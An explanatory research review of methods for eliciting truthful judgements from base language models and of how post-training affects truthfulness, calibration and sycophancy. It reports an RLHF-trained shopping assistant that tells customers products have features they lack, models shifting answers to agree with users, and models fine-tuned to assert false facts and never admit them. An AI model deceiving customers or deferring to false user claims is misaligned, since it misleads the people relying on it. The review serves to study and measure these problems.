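Among the consistent sets, the corrections score highest because this model finds them easiest to predict from one another. But calling everything true scores higher still, since the penalty for contradictions is small compared with α. The team did find that maximizing *U*(*D*) alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly:

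1. Give random labels to 8 claims and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that the rule connects to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most likely, given all the others.
4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest *U*(*D*).
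5. Keep the change if *U*(*D*) has risen. If it has fallen by an amount *d*, keep the change with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Step 5 lets the search move away from a poor set of labels early on. It accepts a drop of 10 in the score 37% of the time at the start, but less than 0.1% of the time after 1,000 steps.

Suppose A got the label "True" at random and the search has since labelled C false and D true. The search now picks B, and the model labels it true as well, which contradicts A's label. The repair step compares the two consistent options, which score −138.6 and −21.1, and changes A to false. The search can therefore correct wrong starting labels, and when the team deliberately made all of them wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately. The search often got stuck when every claim started with a random label, and when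 none started with a label, the model had too little context to infer the task.

### How well it worked

The team used Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics task and Llama 3.1 70B for the others, both without post-training. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who later tried to repeat the work, report the 65% figure for the direct question about authors.

| Task | Base model asked directly | With its own ICM labels | With labels from outside |
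|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced labels) |
| Picking which of two blog posts a man wrote | 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

On the first two tasks, a model that had scored at or not much above chance came within about a point of the same model trained on correct answers. It could already make these judgements, but direct questions did not elicit them. Contrast-consistent search reached only 63% on TruthfulQA, even at its best layer. Fine-tuning Llama on labels from GPT-4o gave 81.9%, so GPT-4o, despite extensive training on human feedback, was a worse source of labels about misconceptions than the base model itself.

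The blog task is useful because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on the test posts and 53.8% on the training posts, so labels from people like them would have taught the model little. The model must have picked up the relevant differences in style from its pretraining text. Its ability exceeds ordinary human judgement, although it came from human writing.

The researchers were suspicious of such good results, so they repeated the runs on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them reproduced the findings on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. To check whether the models just tolerate noisy labels, they also made label sets as accurate as ICM's but with random mistakes, and these worked clearly worse. ICM's mistakes apparently fit how the model already represents the task, whereas random mistakes make the task harder to infer.

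A larger experiment used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. The team had it label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", fine-tuned it into a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. For the labelling, they changed ICM to fine-tune on most of the data and relabel the rest, because that many long examples don't fit in a prompt. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

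This is weaker evidence about truth than the TruthfulQA result, because honesty was only one of three qualities in the instruction, and the judge was Claude 4 Opus's production reward model, which probably reflects human preferences itself. The average also doesn't show that human labels had an advantage on two difficult sets of comparisons, where the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% and most of the others were close to guessing.

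### What people still supplied

ICM uses no labels, but people write the task description, which determines which of the model's concepts the search finds. The team showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Llama 70B did no better than chance when told only to judge which poem was better. The base model has a concept of a good poem, but that concept has nothing to do with the sun, so searching for coherent labels could not reveal the researchers' private preference. The failure is also evidence that the procedure did not leak the labels, since a leak would have let it succeed.

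The consistency rule is a more serious problem for TruthfulQA, the dataset that matters most here. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that ICM's rule for this dataset was based on the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Saint Petersburg. If a model correctly labels London false because it hosts the British government, the rule forces the same correct label on Saint Petersburg, even if the model's own prediction for Saint Petersburg is uncertain.

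So the TruthfulQA result is not strictly label-free, but the leak probably doesn't explain most of it. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, performance on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. Shrivastava and colleagues also used a simpler method without the rule, and its results got closer to those from correct labels with each round. The leak doesn't affect the other tasks, where the rule is only that contradictory answers can't both be right.

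They also found that the prompts ended with a stray space. Llama's tokens for words usually include the space before the word, so a space that is its own token is almost always followed by a number, and the stray space made the model predict one. Removing it improved the model's answers slightly when it was asked directly and more when the prompt included a few examples. On the blog task, their base model reached about 75% when asked directly, ten points more than in the original paper. They don't know exactly why, but the prompt seems to have caused some of the gap between what the model could judge and what it answered.

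Llama's base models may have been pretrained partly on benchmark questions or instruction data, which would weaken the case that their sense of true and false comes from ordinary text.

### Simpler methods and failed replications

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with its official code, although the original team confirmed that both groups used the same settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Without correct labels to compare against, nobody would know when to stop the search. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues that they had run into similar trouble.

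However, their simpler methods worked surprisingly well. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt, half "True" and half "False", alone closed 53 to 93% of the gap between asking the base model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. (If those two approaches score 50% and 70%, a method that scores 65% closes 75% of the gap.) For Alpaca, a single example with a random label did almost as well as correctly labelled ones.

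Random labels contain no information about which claims are true. They only show the model what kind of question it is answering and what form the answer takes. Results with random labels are cleaner evidence than ICM about where the model's sense of truth comes from, because no search or consistency rule could supply the answers.

On GSM8K, random labels took the model to only about 61%, compared with 68% for correct ones. The team closed much of the remaining gap with bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. Combined with a consistency rule, bootstrapping closed 83 to 100% of the gap, and 91 to 99% when they fine-tuned the model. They conclude that bootstrapping and the consistency rule account for most of ICM's performance, though bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly. In the comments on the forum post announcing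 *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a co-author of the paper wrote that he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential.

Fine-tuning on correct labels outperformed the label-free methods when there was more training data. With about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, it improved by roughly ten points on GSM8K and Alpaca, while the label-free methods mostly didn't improve and some fell to 50 to 55%. A few thousand labels seem mainly to bring out a judgement the model already has, while tens of thousands can also teach it something new.

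Other researchers have had more success with ICM itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to everyday moral judgements and reached at least 81% accuracy with each of four base models, including OLMo 2 13B. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used it to find the opinions of particular groups. ICM worked well with Llama 3.1 70B, but with Olmo 3 7B its examples gave worse results than no examples on three of four datasets.

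That failure is inconvenient because the Olmo 3 models are among the few whose training data anyone can search. A useful next test would be to give randomly labelled examples, then bootstrapped ones, to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it was at the end of pretraining, before it had seen any instruction data. If accuracy were as high at that stage as after midtraining, ordinary text would be the likely source of the model's sense of true and false.

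### Why coherent answers might be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

coherence = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

An efficient code uses about −log₂ *p* bits to describe something with probability *p*. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description, given what the model has learned.

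In their example, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of the four combinations with mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries. If we ask about burgers alone, mayonnaise is the least likely answer, at 0.3 compared with 0.35 for each alternative, and the same is true of fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the others. Asking one question at a time can therefore miss the most coherent set of answers.

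A short description also limits how misleading a small set of labels can be. Suppose someone knows the correct answers to *N* randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of a set of answers on those *N* questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

√[(2 × description length + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*]

With *N* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 32 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, and 15 points for one that takes 20 bits. Qiu and colleagues prove that penalizing long descriptions, a form of regularization meant to discourage overfitting, gives the best worst-case guarantee when the description lengths come from the model closest to the source of the answers. They argue that in practice this is a pretrained model.

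The paper notes that the theorem gives only a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and assumes that some correct labels are available. It includes no experiment comparing coherence with other forms of regularization. For methods that use no correct labels, it offers only a conjecture that the pretrained model already fills the role of the labels.

Qiu and colleagues say explicitly that the supervision in these methods comes from pretraining. However, "accuracy" in their theory means agreement with whatever source produced the data. If that source is web text, a pretrained model may be the best available guide to what people write, but the theorem doesn't show that it is a guide to what is true.

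One of their experiments suggests that preference training makes coherence a worse guide to truth. They used Qwen3 models to measure the coherence of eight assistants' answers to research questions. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the link between coherence and an assistant's public rating strengthened most for base models and least for chat models. The sample of eight assistants is small, and the ratings come from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), so they measure popularity as well as accuracy.

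### When an error is as coherent as the truth

One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be very coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that its claims contradict most of the pretraining text, so a pretrained model gives the whole set of claims a low probability. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

Their reply applies less well to ICM, which uses a slightly different measure. Coherence scores how predictable each answer is from the earlier ones, while mutual predictability scores how predictable it is from all the others. Suppose that only 1% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and that the other four combinations share the rest equally. The coherence of mayonnaise on both falls to −6.64, well below the −2.01 of the others. But its mutual predictability is still a perfect 0, because each half implies the other, while each of the other combinations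 scores −2. Mutual predictability can therefore favour a rare set of beliefs whose parts imply one another, such as some conspiracy theories.

A popular error is a problem for both measures, since the pretraining text supports it. In the example with four claims, the search labeled the corrections true only because they were easier for the model to predict than the myths. If we swap the 0.90 and the 0.80, the same search labels both myths true. Krestnikov's models had the same problem during training, when they couldn't favor the truth over a consistent false rule. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect these methods to work where a false belief is widespread and consistent.

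Experiments by Mahbub and colleagues show that the search readily finds what people believe. When the task named a country, Llama 3.1 70B used ICM labels to predict that country's most common survey answers with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% using labels from the surveys. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The procedure was essentially the one used for the results on misconceptions, with a different task description. Coherence helps the model stick to one point of view, but the prompt has to specify which one.

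Prompting a base model to judge truth doesn't always make it do so. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked base models whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. They chose the statements so that political leaning did not predict accuracy. With nearly every method, the labels matched the political leaning better than the facts. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it takes less compute, so ICM itself might do better, but its score does not reward accuracy over political leaning.

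They also added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how prominent a feature is in the model. These were all base models, which suggests that another person's opinion can interfere with truth judgements even without preference training.

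The methods were also overconfident about questions that have no factual answer. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, Canavan and colleagues report that after bootstrapping on a mix of mathematics and political opinions, the model marked every liberal opinion as correct.

Reinforcement learning without labels has a similar weakness. A common version samples many answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding a model for its confidence, or for agreement among its answers, strengthens the preferences it starts with and doesn't add knowledge. This helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right. But suppose it gives a popular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability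 0.4. If the majority answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.92.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which each round of training makes a wrong majority larger. Wrong majorities are also more common on harder questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark and 73% in a harder one. Stabilizing the training can delay a collapse, but it can't correct a consistently wrong majority.

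Checking whether the majority answer is correct requires a signal from outside the model. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof of the answer, and the review reports that training with this check matched training on correct answers for three models. For a widespread misconception about history or health, someone has to gather and judge evidence, which brings back human labels.

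## Checking whether answers still follow the model's own judgement

A base model can judge many claims correctly with few labels or none, but an assistant trained from it may still give answers that don't match those judgements. A truthfulness benchmark can't show why an answer is wrong, because a model that can no longer tell true claims from false ones gets the same score as one that can but still answers falsely. To separate the two cases, a researcher has to measure both the model's judgements and its answers, before and after preference training.

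### Comparing belief with claim

The researcher starts with statements whose truth is known and estimates the model's belief in each one from a multiple-choice question, from token probabilities or from a probe. The model then does an ordinary task in which the statement comes up, and a judge records whether it asserted the statement. This gives three associations to follow through training:

| Association | If training confused the model about the facts | If training only weakened its commitment to reporting them |
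|---|---|---|
| Fact and claim | Falls | Falls |
| Fact and belief | Falls | Stays the same |
| Belief and claim | Stays the same | Falls |

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a measure of the last association. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to the truth. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where

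*r* = (average belief when the model claims "true" − average belief when it claims "false") / σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and *q* is the share of "true" claims. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs exactly, and 1 means the two are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, so the sign of *r* matters too.

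Suppose a model gives half of the statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and asserts only the first half. Then *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If training leads it to also assert 80% of the other half, *r* drops to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, even though the model's probabilities have not changed.

The index is informative only when the model's beliefs vary. From a second set of scenarios, Liang and colleagues kept only those whose prompts state a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risk, and asked whether the model believed the drawback and whether it disclosed it. GPT-4o mini scored 0.952, but this may not reflect near-total indifference. A model that reads the drawback in its prompt will probably believe it nearly every time, and beliefs that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with what the model discloses.

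The result also depends on how the researcher measures belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work by Kumaran in which token probabilities tracked whether an answer was correct, while models' stated confidence better predicted whether they would later commit to the answer or abstain. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has models rate the same answer twice, once for how defensible it is and once for how likely it is to be true. This separates commitment from belief, but both ratings are still self-reports.

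*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a question asked afterwards shows which answer the model favours now, which may not be the one it favoured when it made the claim. The model's earlier answer can also influence the result. According to work cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Asking about belief in a fresh conversation avoids this influence.

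A probe doesn't depend on what the model outputs, but it can fail when the input format changes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on a base model processing plain statements, then applied it to chat conversations. They warn that it may detect truth poorly there.

### A shopping assistant before and after RLHF

Liang and colleagues' main experiment uses a simulated online shop. The assistant sees a table of features for three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The researchers wrote three versions of the cheapest product's entry, one where it has the feature, one where it lacks it, and one where no value is listed. This gave 3,600 scenarios. A language model then classified what the assistant told the customer.

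The RLHF models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The feedback in that paper came from Llama 3.1 70B rather than from people. The model played a customer who talked to the assistants of two stores, chose a product, and said which store's service was more satisfactory before finding out whether the product was suitable. In each of ten scenarios used as a check, the majority of 30 human participants preferred the same store as the simulated customer.

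The table shows how often Llama 3 8B made each claim before and after this training.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Claimed the product has the feature | Said it was unknown | Claimed the product lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

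Liang and colleagues summarize the link between fact and claim with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the claims don't depend on the facts and 1 when the facts determine them. For a table with three rows and three columns,

V = √(χ²/2*n*)

where *n* is the number of scenarios and χ² measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the claims ignored the facts. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The same formula applied to their results for Llama 2 7B gives a fall from about 0.43 to 0.21. The claims still carried some information after training, because the assistant denied the feature much more often when the product really lacked it.

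The "before" models already greet customers and offer help like any chat assistant, so they have probably had some post-training. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more round of preference training.

The cause was what the simulated customer could see when giving feedback. When the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before judging the service, the same kind of training made the assistant more truthful. *RLHS* tested both versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people:

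| | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both assistants at first, so their immediate ratings would not have shown which one had misled them. Feedback given after the outcome didn't remove every problem. In one example, the assistant recommended a suitable dishwasher but didn't mention the other two, one of which was also suitable and cheaper.

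### Confused or uncommitted

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what is true. V can't show this, because it measures the link between facts and claims and would fall in either case. The relevant evidence is the Bullshit Index, which rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Positive claims also increased most where the model gave the feature a low probability, so the claims did move away from the measured beliefs.

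But the conclusion also requires the beliefs to have stayed accurate, and the paper doesn't report how well they matched the facts before and after training. Their accuracy is hard to judge because the model can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the product contains the feature, although its claim to the customer can also be "uncertain". When the table lists no value, neither answer is right, and even a model that honestly tells the customer it doesn't know must pick one as its belief. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

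*RLHS* gives another reason for doubt. It reports tests of an RLHF version of Llama 3 8B on HaluEval, in which a model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a response contains made-up content. After RLHF, accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 for answers to questions and from 0.58 to 0.51 for summaries, about the level of guessing, but hardly changed for dialogues. The model may have become worse at recognizing falsehoods, or only more inclined to give one of the two answers. Either change could also affect its answers to yes-or-no questions about belief.

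Even if Liang and colleagues are right, their experiment provides little evidence about knowledge from pretraining, because the assistant could read the correct answer in its prompt and only had to report it. The experiment doesn't show whether RLHF has the same effect when a model must recall the facts.

A more recent experiment with recalled facts found that two measures of belief can disagree. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6 27B write wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports and repeatedly make them worse. They sorted these answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned the model on them. After training, the model's open-ended answers to new questions were about as wrong as the ones it had learned from. Its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true answer, but the more wrong the training answers had been,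 the less well a truth probe could tell answers of that kind from correct ones.

Judged by multiple choice alone, this model looks uncommitted, but the probe suggests that it is also partly confused. Liang and colleagues used only multiple choice. The result shows that a conclusion about belief needs more than one measure, but it doesn't show how RLHF affects either measure, because this model was trained with SFT.

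Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models to assert a single false fact about a recent event, using 12 events whose true outcome the model already favoured. One set of training answers came from a model that was told to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. Another came from a model that was given a coherent account of a world in which the outcome was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training. They then measured how much of the original belief survived:

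surviving belief = (average probe score for true statements − average for false ones) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

All the models trained on the instructed answers asserted the false fact, but the surviving belief differed a lot between facts. After training on the coherent accounts, the surviving belief was below zero for most facts, meaning the probe now ranked the false version above the true one. Models can therefore make the same false claim with quite different internal representations, depending on how the training text presents it. Preference labels don't usually come with a coherent false account, so they may leave more of the original belief in place, but these experiments didn't test this.

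### Truthfulness scores at each stage

Most developers don't measure a model's beliefs and its claims separately, but some publish truthfulness scores for each stage of training. An early study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), found that post-training lowered these scores. It trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B, on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then either reinforcement learning or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, and most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning.

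The 25% fall is probably relative. The questions had four or five options, so guessing scores 20 to 25%, and models this small had little room to lose 25 percentage points. Human feedback may still have contributed to the SFT result, because people's preferences determined which answers the models learned to imitate. An early language model wrote those answers, so some of the fall may be due to their quality.

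Scores for the later Tülu 3 models moved the other way. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report the following results after each stage of post-training. The final models had also been trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. PopQA tests recall of facts, many about obscure subjects.

| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
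| 8 billion parameters | TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| 70 billion parameters | TruthfulQA | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | PopQA | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |

DPO raised the TruthfulQA scores by about nine and twelve points, while recall stayed the same or fell slightly. The models had become more likely to favour a correct answer over a popular myth when offered both, apparently without learning more facts. The comparison doesn't include base-model scores, so it can't show whether post-training as a whole made the models more truthful.

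The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. Lambert and colleagues used larger models and got most of their preference labels from GPT-4o, which rated truthfulness explicitly. Their TruthfulQA score measures how much probability a model gives to true answers after six examples, whereas Li and colleagues had the model pick an option without examples. A small model that had learned to chat from HH-RLHF could have become worse at picking an option in the required format without becoming worse at recognizing the truth.

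Results from 2025 also depend on what the training rewarded. *RLHS* tested Llama 3 8B on TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. The model's average accuracy at avoiding or recognizing made-up content was 0.44 before the shop training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training on feedback given once the outcome was known. Wei and colleagues more than halved wrong answers by rewarding correctness directly. So preference training has no fixed effect on truthfulness, and an average over published models mostly reflects which labels their developers chose.

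Treating TruthfulQA as a record of what models say is also a problem, because its multiple-choice form is closer to the belief measure in *Machine Bullshit* than to the claims a customer would hear. A model could score higher on TruthfulQA after preference training and still say more false things in conversation.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration offers another way to check whether a model's judgement survives post-training. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence:

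ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If half the answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.5, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.15.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the best-known source for the finding that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it for the claim that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when models wrote their own answers to factual questions. The post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 were overconfident compared with their base models.

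To see whether post-training had destroyed the information or only changed how it appeared in the output, they trained a linear map from the assistant's final-layer activations, *h*, to those of the base model reading the same text:

mapped activations = *Wh* + *b*

The base model's output layer then turned the mapped activations into a probability for each token of the assistant's answer, and the average of these probabilities was the new confidence. Training the map required questions but no correct answers. The table gives the ECE for OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA.

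| Confidence measure | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Probabilities from the mapped activations | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

The token probabilities became less reliable at each stage, but the map recovered good calibration every time. It worked about as well on datasets it had not been trained on. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't entirely remove the calibration information. The model's stated confidence improved over the same stages, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that post-training made calibration better, not worse.

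A low ECE doesn't show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time could assign 0.6 confidence to every answer and have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, is a better check because it would give this model 0.24, where zero is perfect. For the final OLMo 2 model, the map improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.197. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single number fitted to correct answers, did about as well, at 0.194. So much of the damage on TriviaQA was that confidence had become too high overall, which is easy to reverse.

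Base models are not always well calibrated either. On Natural Questions, a harder set, the base model's confidence in the OLMo 2 assistant's answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23, compared with 0.44 for the assistant's own confidence.

Other work suggests that preference training can also make a model's confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, which no overall adjustment of confidence would repair. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the average AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.879 after SFT and 0.785 after DPO. DPO lowered the ECE, but only because the model's accuracy rose closer to its high confidence.

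The same paper restored good calibration by fine-tuning Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia, the training data was the models' own correct answers. The recovery is weaker evidence than Tan and colleagues' map that the information had survived, because selecting correct answers requires labels and the fine-tuning could have taught the models something new.

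When a model reasons before answering, how reliable its confidence is also depends on where in the reasoning researchers measure it. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgement of its own outputs, confidence was useful early on but could later become higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Averaging confidence over the whole reasoning would have hidden some of this information. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, using confidence from only the reliable parts to choose among several answers beat a majority vote by 6.1 points.

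These results affect the comparison between a model's beliefs and its claims, because token probabilities are a common measure of belief and post-training changes them even when the underlying information survives. Tan and colleagues' map could help test the interpretation in *Machine Bullshit*. A researcher could train the map on ordinary questions, apply it to the shopping assistant's answers to the belief question, and check whether the resulting beliefs match the product table. If the beliefs matched the table as well after RLHF as before, but the claims to customers matched it less well, the assistant would have kept its knowledge of the products and stopped reporting it.

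## Tracing deference to the user through the stages of training

An assistant can't be both truthful and agreeable when a user states a false belief. If a model answers a question correctly when the user offers no opinion but switches to a wrong answer when the user suggests it, ignorance can't explain the error. Testing for sycophancy is therefore the clearest behavioural way to tell whether a model's answers still follow its judgement. Repeating the test at each checkpoint shows at which stage of training the model starts to favour agreement over accuracy.

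Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that early studies disagreed about which stage of training produces sycophancy. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. That year Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy in assistants to preference labels that favour agreement, and this became the usual explanation.

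### How far a claim moves a model

Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model saw every multiple-choice question once alone and once after a line such as "I think the answer is B". The team read the probabilities of the option letters where the model was about to answer, and calculated three things:

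gap = log P(the model's own answer) − log P(the answer named in the line)

push = gap without the line − gap with the line

flip = the named answer becomes the most likely one

The gap without the line is the model's firmness on that question. A flip can happen only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Suppose that a user names the same wrong answer to a base model and to the assistant made from it, with a push of 2 on both:

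| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer at first | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the wrong answer at first | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Firmness | 1.10 | 4.58 |
| Gap after a push of 2 | −0.90 | 2.58 |
| Odds of the correct answer over the wrong one | 0.41 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| Flips | Yes | No |

A push of 4 from the user would move the assistant twice as far as the user moved the base model, but the assistant would still keep its answer. A researcher who counted only changed answers would therefore call the assistant less sycophantic than the base model. For the same reason, the assistant would also keep a wrong answer when the user was right.

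The real models resembled this example. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up about two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. In this setting, the assistants flipped less often than their base models, even though the user's claim shifted them at least as much. According to Yao and colleagues, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer. That study compared base and instruction-tuned models from six families but did not establish where the base models' firmness comes from.

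Moving by a similar amount on every question can be reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever they were before, so a user's claim should overturn some loosely held answers and leave firm ones unchanged. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correctly answered questions into five equal groups by how firmly it held the answers. Within a model, the shift differed between groups by a factor of two or three at most, and the flip rate fell steeply from the loosest group to the firmest.

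### Deference to a claim in the prompt

The team also varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was, and how strongly they stated it. For ten pairs of lines, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, they checked which line influenced the model more. Testing each pair on five base models and their released versions, with four question sets, gave 200 comparisons. In 196 of them, the same line had more influence on both the base model and the released model.

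The ranking of sources therefore develops before post-training. This fits the fine-tuning experiments with conflicting biographies, in which a model learned to favour some sources over others just by predicting text.

However, much of the push comes from the mention of a letter rather than from deference, because seeing a letter makes a model more likely to repeat it. The line "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, yet it produced between half and all of the push that the professor's statement did. In base models, a professor or the user added only about 1 to the push of this bare mention, and the unreliable stranger added almost nothing. Post-training raised the amount added by the professor and the user to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama 3.1 models. The order of the sources therefore came from pretraining, though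 in three lineages post-training created much of the difference between them.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about base models. They tested five model families on seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, irrelevant facts and example questions with wrong answers. In four of the families, the base model flipped its answer on at most 4% as many questions as the assistant did. In OLMo 2, the flip rate on questions the model could answer rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

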